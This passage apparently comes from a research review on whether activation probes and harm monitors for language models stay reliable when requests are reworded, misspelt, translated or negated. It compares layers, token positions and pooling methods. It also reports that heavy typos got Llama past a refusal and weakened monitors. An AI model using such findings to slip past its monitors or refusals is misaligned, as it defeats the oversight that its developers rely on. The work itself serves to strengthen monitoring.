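Sadiekh and colleagues also replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed Polar Consistency by 0.274 on average and the Contradiction Index by 0.322. The changes would have been small if the probe had only been reacting to an extra word. "Not" appeared in about half of the harmful statements and half of the safe ones, so its presence alone was a poor clue to the label.

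The evidence on rephrasing is weaker because it compares averages over two datasets rather than each statement with its own paraphrase. One dataset contained pairs made by negation. The other was a mixed set that included freely worded opposites, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". The two numbers differed by only 0.030 and 0.073 between the datasets, which Sadiekh and colleagues take as robustness to rephrasing. But the averages could be this close even if individual statements moved a long way in opposite directions.

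### Correcting features for chance

Feature sensitivity is the chance that an SAE feature active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. A feature that fires on almost everything will have high sensitivity regardless of what the text means. Subtracting the rate at which the feature fires on paraphrases of unrelated text corrects for this.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied rarely active features in GPT-2. When one of these features was active on a source text, it was also active on that text's paraphrase 69.0% of the time and on a paraphrase of a different text 45.2% of the time. Subtracting the second rate from the first corrects for chance and leaves 23.8 percentage points. Dividing this by the largest possible difference, 1 − 0.452, gives 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement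 between human raters, uses the same scaling.

The chance rate is worth measuring directly. It was far higher than the few percent a tester might have guessed from general text, where these features fire on only 0.5–5% of activations. The reason may be that the test averaged each text's activations into a single vector. The correction can also shrink an apparent improvement. A training method that Huang and colleagues tried raised the first rate to 75.5%, but it also raised the second to 50.7%, so the gap grew by only one percentage point.

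A monitor's flip rate on paraphrases, meaning how often its verdict changes, also needs to be compared with the rate for unrelated requests. If a monitor flags 90% of harmful requests, two unrelated harmful requests get different verdicts 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. A flip rate of 12% on paraphrases is only a third lower than that.

### Controls for wording

A probe can do well on a test because the two classes differ in some way unrelated to the target. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) checked two datasets for this by classifying prompts on length alone. On the first, which combined harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark with ordinary instructions from another source, length reached an AUROC of 0.688. On the second, XSTest, it reached only 0.534, close to chance. XSTest's safe prompts are hard negatives, meaning that they resemble unsafe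 ones. A monitor tested on hard negatives can't rely on harmless text looking harmless, so probes that score near 1 on easy negatives often do much worse on hard ones.

Making pairs by editing can introduce new giveaways. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, tested probes for malicious instructions planted in the web pages and tool outputs that an AI agent reads. Planting text always lengthens the prompt. A classifier given only four numbers, including the change in prompt length, separated planted from clean text perfectly, while the probes reached AUROCs of 0.705 and 0.771. Target-reversing edits can avoid this problem if equal numbers go from harmful to harmless and from harmless to harmful, and if the lengths stay similar.

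Another safeguard is to hold out whole phrasings. In an ordinary random split, the same phrasing can appear in both training and test data, and the probe can succeed by recognising it. Kwon wrote eight phrasings for each of two intentions, wanting praise and wanting criticism, then trained on seven and tested on the eighth. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses which words occur but not their order, got 48% right on the held-out phrasings, so the words it learned from the training phrasings did not identify the intention in new ones. The activation probe got 74% at layer 6 and 100% at layer 24. When Kwon deliberately used wording that revealed the answer, the probe got 100% at every layer, so without held-out phrasings the early layers would have looked as good as the late ones.

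A probe with thousands of inputs can fit noise, so Kwon trained probes on shuffled labels to measure how well they could score by luck, rather than assuming 50%. The best such score at those layers was 56%.

A probe can beat a word-based classifier without using any information specific to the monitored model. Mishra and colleagues trained their baselines on the same 2,000 examples per class as their probes. On the rewrites, a linear probe at the end of the instruction reached an AUROC of 0.809, and a classifier using TF-IDF (word counts that give more weight to distinctive words) reached 0.75. A classifier using a small off-the-shelf model of sentence meaning reached 0.794, and the probe clearly beat it on only 3 of the 15 models. A developer could therefore have ranked the rewrites nearly as well without reading the monitored model's activations.

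### Frozen and retrained probes

A frozen probe keeps the weights it learned from the original texts. Testing it on rewrites shows whether a monitor already in use would still work on them. A retrained probe learns new weights from the rewrites, and testing it shows whether their activations still contain usable information about the target. If the frozen probe fails and the retrained one succeeds, the information is still there but the old weights no longer detect it. A useful intermediate test keeps the old weights and changes only the threshold.

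On Schwarz's matched pairs, the average of the two error rates for the Llama model was 49% with both the probe and threshold frozen, and 33% when Schwarz reset the threshold using other matched pairs. Classifiers that Schwarz trained on matched pairs had error rates of 4–11% across three models. They read a different position and layer from the frozen probes, so new weights may not explain the whole improvement.

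A retrained probe can also learn new shortcuts. Word-count classifiers trained on the same pairs had error rates of 12–16%, so most of what the retrained probes recovered was available from the wording. A retrained probe therefore needs to be compared with a retrained text baseline, and all versions of a text have to be on the same side of the train-test split.

### Checking that the meaning survived

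Checking whether a paraphrase kept the target is much the same task as the monitor's, and a precise rule helps. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) asked raters to accept a reworded question only if it added, removed or changed no key entity, relation or condition, and kept the intent that determines the answer. At least three graduate students judged each pair, and the majority decided.

Even so, people disagree. In *Brittlebench* (2026), human raters gave matching answers 89% of the time. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), three annotators judged whether two prompts set the same task, with a kappa of 0.78, usually considered substantial agreement. Agreement also varied with the type of rewrite. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), two annotators agreed fairly well on changes of preposition and on formal style, but poorly on synonyms and on switches between active and passive voice. They judged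 how natural the paraphrases sounded as well as what they meant, so some of that disagreement was probably about style.

Language-model judges are cheap enough to check every pair. *Brittlebench* compared them with humans twice, and they agreed on 94% of yes-or-no decisions and gave exactly the same rating on a five-point scale 83% of the time. Here too, high agreement can be uninformative, because a judge that accepts everything will nearly always agree with the humans when nearly all the paraphrases are good. *Brittlebench* guarded against this by mixing in plausible but deliberately faulty paraphrases.

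Judges have other weaknesses. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that their verdicts were often inconsistent when someone reworded their instructions. They may also refuse to assess the texts that matter most to a harm monitor. David and colleagues' judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, declined all six pairs based on one biosecurity prompt. From the model's replies to the other 594 pairs, it judged that the model had understood the same intent in 94.6% of pairs but had given equivalent replies in only 76.6%. A typo can therefore require a new label for a monitor of behaviour even when it doesn't for a monitor of intent.

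Asking the judge about the target is safer than asking about meaning in general. Schwarz had GPT-5.6 Sol label each of the 900 requests as harmful or harmless without seeing the other request in its pair, and the labels matched Schwarz's own on 94.2%. Dropping every pair with a contradicted label left 432 of the 450 pairs and changed no AUROC by more than about 0.023.

For translated prompts, a tester can translate them back and compare the result with the original. Balani and Panda did this only to compare translation quality between languages, using chrF, which measures overlap in short strings of characters on a scale from 0 to 100. Spanish scored 76.6 and Amharic 55.5. This method has no known error rate as a check on whether a request is still harmful. A back-translation that loses the word "not" still shares almost all its characters with the original, while a good one in different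 words scores low. Translating back can also add new errors.

### What faulty paraphrases do to the result

If a supposed paraphrase reverses the target, a good monitor will change its verdict and the test will record an error. Let f be the share of such faults, r the monitor's flip rate on good paraphrases, and c its flip rate on reversing edits. The measured flip rate is

(1 − f) × r + f × c

Fault rates vary a lot. The judge in *Brittlebench* rejected only 5 of 2,400 paraphrases. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), GPT-5.1 rejected 2% of paraphrased reasoning in science, 7% in mathematics and 8% in logic. With f at 8%, monitor B's flip rate rises from 12% to 17.8%, while A's rises only from 4% to 6.1%. The faults cost B more because B is better at noticing that the target has changed. (Many real faults only lose a detail and don't reverse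 the target, so the true inflation is probably smaller.)

Faulty rewrites distort the worst result over n rewrites most. With five rewrites per text and 8% of them faulty, 1 − 0.92⁵ = 34% of texts have at least one faulty rewrite, which can produce the worst result. Faulty reversing edits make a monitor look less sensitive than it is. If 10% of them leave the target unchanged, B's measured sensitivity drops from 85% to 77.7%.

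Tightening the filter and measuring again is one way to find out how much faulty paraphrases matter. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) did this when studying how consistently models answer reworded questions. Human raters had already agreed in over 92% of cases that the paraphrases kept their meaning, and the models' answers were still inconsistent when the study kept only paraphrases that every language-model judge accepted. If a monitor's flip rate falls sharply under a stricter filter, faulty paraphrases may have caused much of the apparent instability. But strict judges may also favour rewrites that barely differ from the original, which are easier for the monitor, so the comparison is fair only between rewrites that change about the same amount of text.

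## Whether the meaning survives rewording inside the model

When a frozen probe fails on a good paraphrase, training on more varied wording may fix it. But if the rewording has weakened the separation between harmful and harmless requests in the activations, a retrained probe would do badly too. The developer would then have to take the activations from another layer or token, or monitor with a different model.

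Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token, so an ideal decoder could recover the whole text and its meaning from that activation. But monitoring depends on whether a probe can still detect the target after a rewording, and a probe is only a weighted sum or a small network trained on a limited number of examples. Haller and colleagues found that detection gets steadily harder as the text gets stranger, while Kwon found a case where a probe detects the target perfectly in new wording.

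### Truth in unfamiliar text

Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version of a dataset and tested it on that same version. A probe trained only on the original version couldn't have shown whether the meaning survived rewording. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), for example, an honesty direction fitted on the original questions had an AUROC of at least 0.9997. When the questions were reworded with synonyms, given a new sentence structure, or translated into another language and back, its AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, which is close to chance. A direction fitted on the reworded questions might still have worked.

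Haller and colleagues studied probes that predict whether a statement is true. They used ten models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and four datasets. True-False contains simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA contain questions, which the researchers joined to a right or wrong answer. They fitted a linear probe and a small neural network (the non-linear probe) to the activation at the final token. For comparison, they also asked the model whether each statement was correct and recorded the probability it gave to each reply, a method called P(True).

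The alterations ranged from one to five typing errors, through stray punctuation as often as every five characters, to Yoda's word order and machine translation. To put them on a common scale, the researchers measured each text's perplexity, which is how badly the model predicts the text:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

Here N is the number of tokens, and P is the probability the model gives token uᵢ based on the tokens before it. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short statement probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of this root, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If a typo cuts the last probability to 1/1,024, the perplexity rises to 16.

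High perplexity should mean that a text is unlike what the model saw in training. Haller and colleagues checked this for OLMo, whose training data is public, by counting how often six-word sequences from each statement appeared in that data. Across the altered versions of True-False, the correlation between perplexity and the logarithm of these counts was −0.69. Perplexity is therefore a reasonable but imperfect measure of how unfamiliar a text is.

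Each version of a dataset then gives one point on a graph of the probe's AUROC against average perplexity. The slope of a straight line through the points measures robustness. A flat line means that the probe works equally well on unfamiliar text, and a steeper downward line means that its AUROC falls faster as perplexity rises. Haller and colleagues call their slopes standardised, but several are below −1, which is impossible for a fully standardised slope with one predictor because it is a correlation. The slopes are useful for comparing declines, but not for working out how many points of AUROC a probe loses for a given rise in perplexity.

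On the unaltered True-False statements, all three methods reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. All three then declined, with slopes of −0.43 and −0.46 for the two activation probes and −0.64 for P(True). On MMLU, the non-linear probe's slope was −1.76 over eleven subjects and −0.53 over all subjects. The eleven included three history subjects, which had by far the longest questions and on which performance declined especially fast.

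Gaps in the model's knowledge don't explain the decline. When Haller and colleagues kept only the MMLU questions that the model answered correctly in their original form, the probe started from a higher AUROC but had a slope of −0.67, no better than the −0.53 for all questions.

Larger models did no better, at least by this measure. The table compares two sizes of Llama 3.1 by the slopes for the non-linear probe and for the model's own answers.

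| Dataset | 8B, probe | 8B, P(True) | 70B, probe | 70B, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-False | −0.43 | −0.64 | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.46 | −1.25 | −2.22 | −1.36 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.77 | −0.78 | −1.77 | −0.73 |
| MMLU | −1.76 | −1.95 | −5.30 | −0.92 |

The 70B model's probes declined more steeply than those of any other model, but the model's own answers declined less than its probes on every dataset, so some of the information the probes lost was still available to the model. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because P(True) gives the model six worked examples and several more tokens to process the statement. Still, it is evidence against interpreting the probes' decline as a loss of knowledge.

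At the other extreme, the slope for Gemma-3 4B on True-False was only −0.07, which may reflect real robustness. The linear probes for the two Gemma models had slopes of 0.00 in seven of eight cases, but a probe that never rose above chance would also have a slope of 0.00. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama out of their comparison of sizes for a similar reason. Its AUROC began at 0.59, so it could not fall much before reaching the chance level of 0.5.

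Two alterations broke the pattern. Translation into French or Spanish lowered AUROC more than the small change in perplexity would predict, although translation errors may have contributed. Negation, which isn't a paraphrase because it reverses the correct labels, left AUROC unchanged for both activation probes. This means that a probe trained on negated statements can tell the true ones from the false ones, but a probe trained on ordinary statements might not be able to.

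None of the alterations was a natural paraphrase that a user might write. Haller and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that it is hard to automatically generate paraphrases that keep the meaning and are unusual enough.

### An intention in eight wordings

Kwon ran a harder test, without retraining the probe on the new wording, and got a much better result. The 120 messages form 60 pairs, each about a different finished object. Both messages in a pair end identically, but one sender wants praise and the other wants criticism. Kwon took the activation at the point where Qwen2.5-3B would begin its reply. On held-out phrasings, the probe's score rose from 74% at layer 6 to 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24 of 36, while the bag-of-words classifier stayed at about chance.

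At the best layer, the probe also scored 100% on five other models. Kwon repeated the test on two models before their chat training, and the probe scored 99% on both. The models must therefore have learned to separate these intentions from ordinary text before that training.

A probe could have succeeded just by detecting an instruction, because the senders who want criticism give one, such as to be blunt, and those who want praise don't. Kwon controlled for this with messages in which both senders make a request, for either celebration or criticism. The probe still scored about 90–100% on four models, compared with 69% for the bag-of-words classifier.

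Scores were lower when the sender never stated the intention. A sender might mention that the object is a birthday present for their mother, which suggests a wish for praise, or that it is going into a portfolio, which suggests a wish for criticism. The probe got 87–95% of these right and the bag-of-words classifier 65%. On another contrast, between senders who want sympathy for a problem and those who want it solved, the probe got 71–86% right and the bag-of-words classifier 57%.

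Another doubt about the birthday example is that the probe might be detecting warmth, since presents are a warmer subject than portfolios. Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages for each intention and trained the probe on one kind at a time. The probe was always right when tested on the same kind. A probe trained on warm messages scored 63–83% on neutral ones, depending on the model, and one trained on neutral messages scored 75–80% on warm ones. These scores are above the 50% expected by chance, so the probe must detect more than warmth, but the change of tone alone lowered its accuracy by 17 to 37 percentage points.

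### Why the results differ

Unfamiliar text is the most likely explanation. Kwon's messages are all ordinary English, whereas Haller and colleagues chose alterations that would make the text unlike what the models had seen. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) falls in between, because it probes for factual correctness but uses ordinary wording. A probe on Qwen2-7B was trained on original answers to some TruthfulQA questions. On reworded answers to other questions, it had an AUROC of 0.926, about 7% lower than on answers in their original form. However, the rewording only added a phrase such as "Simply put" to the start of an answer.

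The targets also differ in how much text they depend on. Whether a statement about a city is true can depend on one name, and a typo in that name may keep the model from connecting it with the right facts. In Kwon's messages, a sender who asks for bluntness, mentions flaws and talks about publishing has given three clues to the intention, so losing one would matter little. This would also explain why scores fell when Kwon's senders only hinted at what they wanted.

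Requests for dangerous help can be like either case. A blunt request usually contains several words that reveal its purpose, while a softened one may contain none. Karne's softened requests were in ordinary English, so unfamiliar text can't explain why the harmfulness signal fell so far on them. They are more like Kwon's unstated intentions. Karne's test used a frozen monitor, so it doesn't show whether a retrained probe would recover the signal.

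Kwon's perfect scores also come from a small set of messages, with only eight phrasings of each intention and everything else controlled. The probe also correctly classified all 23 hand-written messages outside the templates, but Kwon wrote those too and describes the exercise as a smoke test. The drop between warm and neutral messages is probably a better guide to performance on varied traffic. So the two studies are compatible. In ordinary text, a linear probe can still detect meaning after a complete change of wording, but this becomes harder when the text is damaged or the meaning is left unsaid.

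### How depth changes the answer

The rise in Kwon's scores with depth fits a common account of language models, in which early layers deal mostly with the words themselves and middle layers combine them into something closer to a meaning. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, tested this on DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, using about 2,000 short sentences. Each sentence had a paraphrase and a "twin" with the same grammatical structure but an unrelated meaning. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" had the paraphrase "The rules must be followed with care" and the twin "We can barely see the stars".

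For each sentence, the researchers found the other sentence with the most similar activations, then checked whether the paraphrases of those two were also close. Their measure is 1 if nearest neighbours always stay nearest neighbours and 0 if there is no relation. For paraphrases, it was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and dropped only at the last layer. For twins, it stayed above 0.7 at every layer when the researchers kept the tokens in order. The central layers therefore carry both the meaning and the sentence structure.

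A monitor can be unstable even when this measure is high. The measure compares how the sentences' activations are arranged relative to one another, so it stays the same if rewording shifts every activation by the same amount. That shift could still move a frozen probe's scores across its threshold.

Acevedo and colleagues also found that meaning and structure are partly separable. They averaged the activations of each sentence's translations into six languages, which should leave mostly the meaning, and removed that component from the original sentence's activations. At the best layer, this reduced how often the correct paraphrase was among a sentence's three closest matches from 85% to 66%. Removing the component for sentence structure instead raised it to 90%. A monitor might gain some stability by discarding information about structure, although the sentences in this test had at most ten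 words and none involved harm.

Negation shows most clearly why reading from too early a layer is a problem. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained truth probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards on statements of the same kind. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning that they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. These probes seem to have detected that Paris and France go together, regardless of the "not". Probes from the middle layers worked well on both kinds of statement.

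A developer who tested only plain statements would have no reason to avoid layer 4. A probe at that layer would also wrongly give the same output when someone adds "not" to a statement. Truth directions for arithmetic, and for counting how many of several cities are in a country, appeared in much later layers than those for single facts, so the right layer also depends on what the probe is meant to detect.

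Something similar can happen with opposites. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published truth probes with classifiers that use only the wording. A probe on Llama-2-13B, trained on statements that one number is larger than another, was right on only 7% of statements that one number is smaller. A probe on the 70B version was right on 55%. When trained on both kinds of statement, the probes on both models were right on 97% of statements about Spanish–English translation. The wording-only classifier was right on 49%, so these probes had learned something more general than which words go with true statements.

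Signs of harm also seem to develop over successive layers. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) fitted a separate direction for harmfulness at every layer and measured each prompt's score along it. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmful prompts scored near zero up to about layer 8, then rose steadily until the last layer, while benign prompts stayed flat or fluctuated. The paper reports the same pattern in three other model families and across paraphrases. The rise began at around layer 7 for jailbreaks but only around layer 19 for social stereotypes. A monitor that reads one layer in the first half of the model could therefore catch jailbreaks but miss social stereotypes.

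Middle layers are not reliably better for every model or every kind of rewording. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) varied whether a query asked for "True/False", "Valid/Invalid" or "Yes/No". The choice affected probes on Gemma-2, mostly in its earlier layers, but did not affect probes on Llama-3.1 at any layer. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) reports that an instruction and its paraphrases changed one model's activations similarly in all but the earliest layers. In LLaVA, which also processes images, the changes were similar mainly in the deeper layers.

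How much of the meaning survives also depends on the size of the rewording. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) compared the SAE features active at the end of a sentence with those active at the end of its rewrite in Gemma-3-27B. For English paraphrases, the overlap averaged 0.63 (1 means identical sets) and hardly varied with depth. For an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, it averaged 0.39 and peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Choosing the right layer may therefore help a monitor more with translation than with rewording within English.

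No layer completely removes the wording. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that one word used in two different senses produced more similar activations than two different words with the same meaning, in nine models with up to 70 billion parameters. In GPT-2, the effect of the shared word shrank with depth, from 0.74 to 0.29 on the study's scale, but never disappeared. A probe on a late layer can therefore still learn to rely on particular words if they help predict the labels in its training data.

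Depth can't explain all of Haller and colleagues' result. They tried six layers for each of the larger models: 16, 20, 24, 28, the eighth from the end and the last. In the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, all six were in the second half, well past the point where Poulis and colleagues' probes failed on negation. But in the 80-layer 70B model, the same choices skip everything between layers 28 and 72, so its steep declines may be partly due to not testing the middle layers.

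The researchers also chose each layer by its performance on the unaltered statements, then used the same layer for the altered ones. A layer that was slightly worse on the unaltered statements might have done better on the altered ones. A developer can check this with little extra work by including reworded texts in the data used to choose the layer.

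## How the place where a probe reads affects its stability

A developer has to choose which tokens a probe reads, as well as which layer. Many probes read only one token, usually the last in the user's message, because attention has carried information from the whole text to that position. David and colleagues found that the choice of tokens largely determines how robust a monitor is to ordinary typing errors.

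### How far a typo turns an activation

They first measured how typos changed the activations themselves in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In 100 ordinary prompts, they replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, choosing typos that kept the number of tokens the same. The activation's length barely changed, so the angle it rotated by, θ, describes nearly all of the change.

Simple geometry turns the angle into a distance. Draw the old and new activations as two arrows of length R from the same point. The line joining their tips is the base of an isosceles triangle, and cutting the triangle in half gives the length of that line, 2R sin(θ/2). A linear probe's score therefore obeys

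|s′ − s| ≤ ‖w‖ × 2R sin(θ/2)

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. A rotation of 10° moves the activation by 0.17R and one of 30° moves it by 0.52R, so the larger rotation can change the score about three times as much. The cosines of the two angles, 0.985 and 0.866, make them look much more alike.

At the altered token, the average rotation was between 43° and 56°, depending on the model and layer, with no trend from early layers to late ones. At these angles, the activation moved by 0.73R to 0.94R, which is nearly its own length. A large change is unsurprising here because a misspelt word enters the model as a different token. Within about ten tokens, the rotation had fallen below 15% of its size at the typo.

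One possible reason is that models repair typos from context. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) asked models to name the word that fits a definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan", with and without a stray character in an important word of the definition. They switched off the 0.5% of neurons (single units inside a layer) that responded most specifically to typos. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, accuracy on misspelt definitions fell from 86% to 73%, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. Accuracy on clean definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%, so these neurons do more than repair typos. No one has tested whether such repair causes the fading that David and colleagues measured.

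### The rotation at the end of the message

Most typos are some distance from the end-of-message token, so the activation a probe reads there is usually rotated less. These are the averages for single edits at layer 31, Llama's last layer.

| Edit | Tokens before the end-of-message token | Rotation at the end-of-message token |
|---|---|---|
| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° |
| Neighbouring-key typo | 10 | 4.7° |
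| Question mark becomes full stop | 1 | 7.9° |
| Question mark becomes slash | 1 | 26.4° |
| A different prompt altogether | – | 34.6° |

Replacing one question mark with a slash turned the activation three quarters as far as replacing the whole prompt (last row). (The paper's discussion gives the range of 43° to 56° for the end-of-message token, but in its measurements that range occurs at the altered token.) In a short message, the effect has few tokens over which to fade. When "France" became "Crance" in a question about the country's capital, the end-of-message activation turned by 44.2°, although the model still answered Paris.

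The score changes by the maximum the bound allows only when the activation moves parallel to w. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a movement in a random direction would typically change the score by about 1/64 of that maximum.

Different typing errors, however, seem to push activations partly in a shared direction. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to recognise misspelt Korean text from the last token's activation. Even on kinds of error absent from training, the probes' average AUROC was between 0.905 and 0.943, depending on the model. If a harm probe's weights overlap with the shared direction, its scores will shift on misspelt text.

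### Three typos and a single-token probe

To test how this affects a monitor, David and colleagues trained a linear probe at the end-of-message token on Llama's last layer. They used 168,440 texts from 29 datasets, about a third of them malicious, and held back a fifth at a time for testing. They then added up to five errors to each test message, 3.3 on average. These could include changing a final question mark to a full stop, adding or removing a final full stop, misplacing a capital, and putting a typo in the last word and another in an earlier word. Most of these errors are right next to the token that the probe reads.

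This is the test in which TPR at 1% FPR fell by 12 points, to 85.4%, while AUROC barely changed. At a looser threshold that allows 5% false alarms, TPR fell by only 2.8 points. Large drops in the scores of a few malicious prompts explain the pattern. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median malicious prompt's score hardly changed, but one in twenty fell by 0.49 or more.

A small neural network reading the same token lost 12.5 points, about the same as the linear probe's 12.0. The network can draw a more complicated boundary between harmful and harmless activations, but it learned that boundary from clean text, so it was never trained to classify activations shifted by typos. It also reads only one token, so it cannot compare that token with others.

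### Pooling many tokens

A probe can instead read many tokens and combine them, which is called pooling. Mean pooling gives every token the same weight. Attention pooling learns a second vector, q, and gives a token with activation h a weight proportional to exp(q·h), so tokens whose activations point along q count most. Maximum pooling keeps only the highest token score.

Suppose a five-token harmful message has token scores of 1, 5, 4, 1 and 4, and that a typing error lowers a token's score by 3. For attention pooling, let the weights be 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. (In a real probe the errors would change the weights too.)

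| Reading | No errors | Error in token 5 | Errors in tokens 1, 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Attention | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The error in token 5 lowers the last-token reading by 3 points and the mean by only 0.6. With three errors, the mean falls by 1.8, while the last-token reading falls no further than before. The maximum stays the same because the errors happen to miss the second token. On harmless text, however, a single error that raises one token's score can raise the maximum, and with it the score of the whole message. *Pool Me Wisely* (2025), which tested pooling methods on deliberately disturbed images, suggests the same trade-off, in which averaging smooths out a disturbance and taking the maximum either removes or amplifies it.

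David and colleagues compared five probes, using pooling designs from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. MultiMax is a form of maximum pooling that finds the highest-scoring token for each of several weight vectors and adds up those scores. The three probes that read all tokens first pass each activation through a small neural network. The researchers tested a typo in every second word as well as the errors near the end. The table shows the change in TPR at 1% FPR, in percentage points.

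| Probe | Errors near the end | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, end-of-message token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, mean of last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Neural network, mean of all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention, all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| MultiMax, all tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Probes that read more than one token lost almost no performance when the misspellings were near the end of the text. When the errors were spread out, the ranking changed, and the network that mean-pools over all tokens went from the smallest loss to the largest. The single-token probe did better with half the words misspelt than with about three errors next to the token it reads.

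David and colleagues attribute the network's collapse to its plain average, which, unlike attention and MultiMax, can't give damaged tokens less weight. That is probably only part of the reason. The probe on the last 16 tokens also takes a plain average, over text in which about half the words contain a typo, but it lost only 4.5 points. The two probes differ in their classifiers and training settings as well as in how many tokens they read, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

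Putting a typo in every second word is a stress test and doesn't represent normal typing. It also affects the monitored model. Llama refused a clean request for the first step in breaking into the Pentagon, but gave general information about the building's security when the request was full of typos. An attacker could therefore use typos to weaken both the monitor and the model's refusals at once.

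A developer can't get the benefit of pooling just by applying an existing last-token probe to every token. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tried this with probes for truthfulness and sentiment on three models. When they scored every token with a direction fitted at the last one and kept the maximum score, AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10 in all six cases. Activations in the middle of a text have a different mean and spread from those at the last token, so the probe has to learn from them. Mean pooling with a newly fitted direction lowered AUROC by at most 0.016.

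Probes that read at different places can score almost the same on data like their training data, yet differ in how well they hold up when the data changes. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct, and scored them on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On data like the training data, averaging over the answer's tokens scored 0.58 and reading only its last token scored 0.57. When the training data came from a different task, the scores were 0.25 and 0.09. A change of task is a much larger shift than a rewording.

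### Pooling by segments

With maximum pooling, one striking word can determine the result, which causes false alarms when a chemist or biologist uses a dangerous-sounding term for a harmless purpose. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a pooling method designed to prevent this. At each position, the method averages the scores of the latest 16 tokens, and it then averages the eight highest of these averages. During training, a penalty on harmless texts also discourages isolated high scores. At a 1% false-positive rate, the method raised the true-positive rate by 35.55% relative to strong probes that also score text as it arrives.

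The method should also dampen the effect of a single typing error. An error that lowers one token's score by 3 lowers each 16-token average containing it by only 3/16, or about 0.19. But if every second token loses 3 points, each average falls by 1.5. The rule doesn't require evidence from separate passages, because the windows advance one token at a time and the eight highest can all come from a single passage of 23 tokens.

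He et al. tested requests written in ciphers that replaced or rearranged the letters, though not paraphrases or typos. When the model couldn't read a cipher, the probe was close to chance, with an AUROC of about 0.6. After fine-tuning taught the model to read it, the same probe reached up to 0.9885 without retraining. A probe can therefore keep working when the text looks completely different, provided the model turns the new text into similar activations.

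### Two repairs for a single-token probe

A developer who wants a probe to keep reading one token can train it on text with errors. David and colleagues gave each training text a random mix of the errors that occur near the end of a message. The retrained probe caught 93.8% of malicious prompts with errors, 3.7 points below its performance on clean text, compared with a gap of 12 points before retraining. Retraining didn't reduce performance on clean text. Some loss remained, partly because even single kinds of error included in the training still lowered performance by up to about 4 points.

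Their other repair moves the reading position. The system adds a fixed, neutral text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, and a newly trained probe reads the last token. The model reuses its stored computation for the message, so only the added tokens need processing. The system then discards them and generates its reply from the original message, so they can't affect the reply. This probe caught 99.3% of clean malicious prompts and 98.7% of those with errors, a loss of 0.6 points. Processing the extra tokens took under 4 milliseconds for a single request.

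Distance explains part of the improvement, since every typo is now at least 30 tokens from the reading position. Placement also matters, as the same added text left about half as much rotation when it was in a separate system message as when it was inside the user's message.

This works only if the effect of a typo fades faster than the information about intent, which also weakens with distance. Mohammad and Bayazıt put harmless text after jailbreak prompts and read the last token. Their detector's F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 86.3 to 85.0 with 50 extra tokens and to 81.5 with 200. Adding 30 tokens should therefore remove little of the information about intent, but adding many more might remove some of it along with the effect of the typos.

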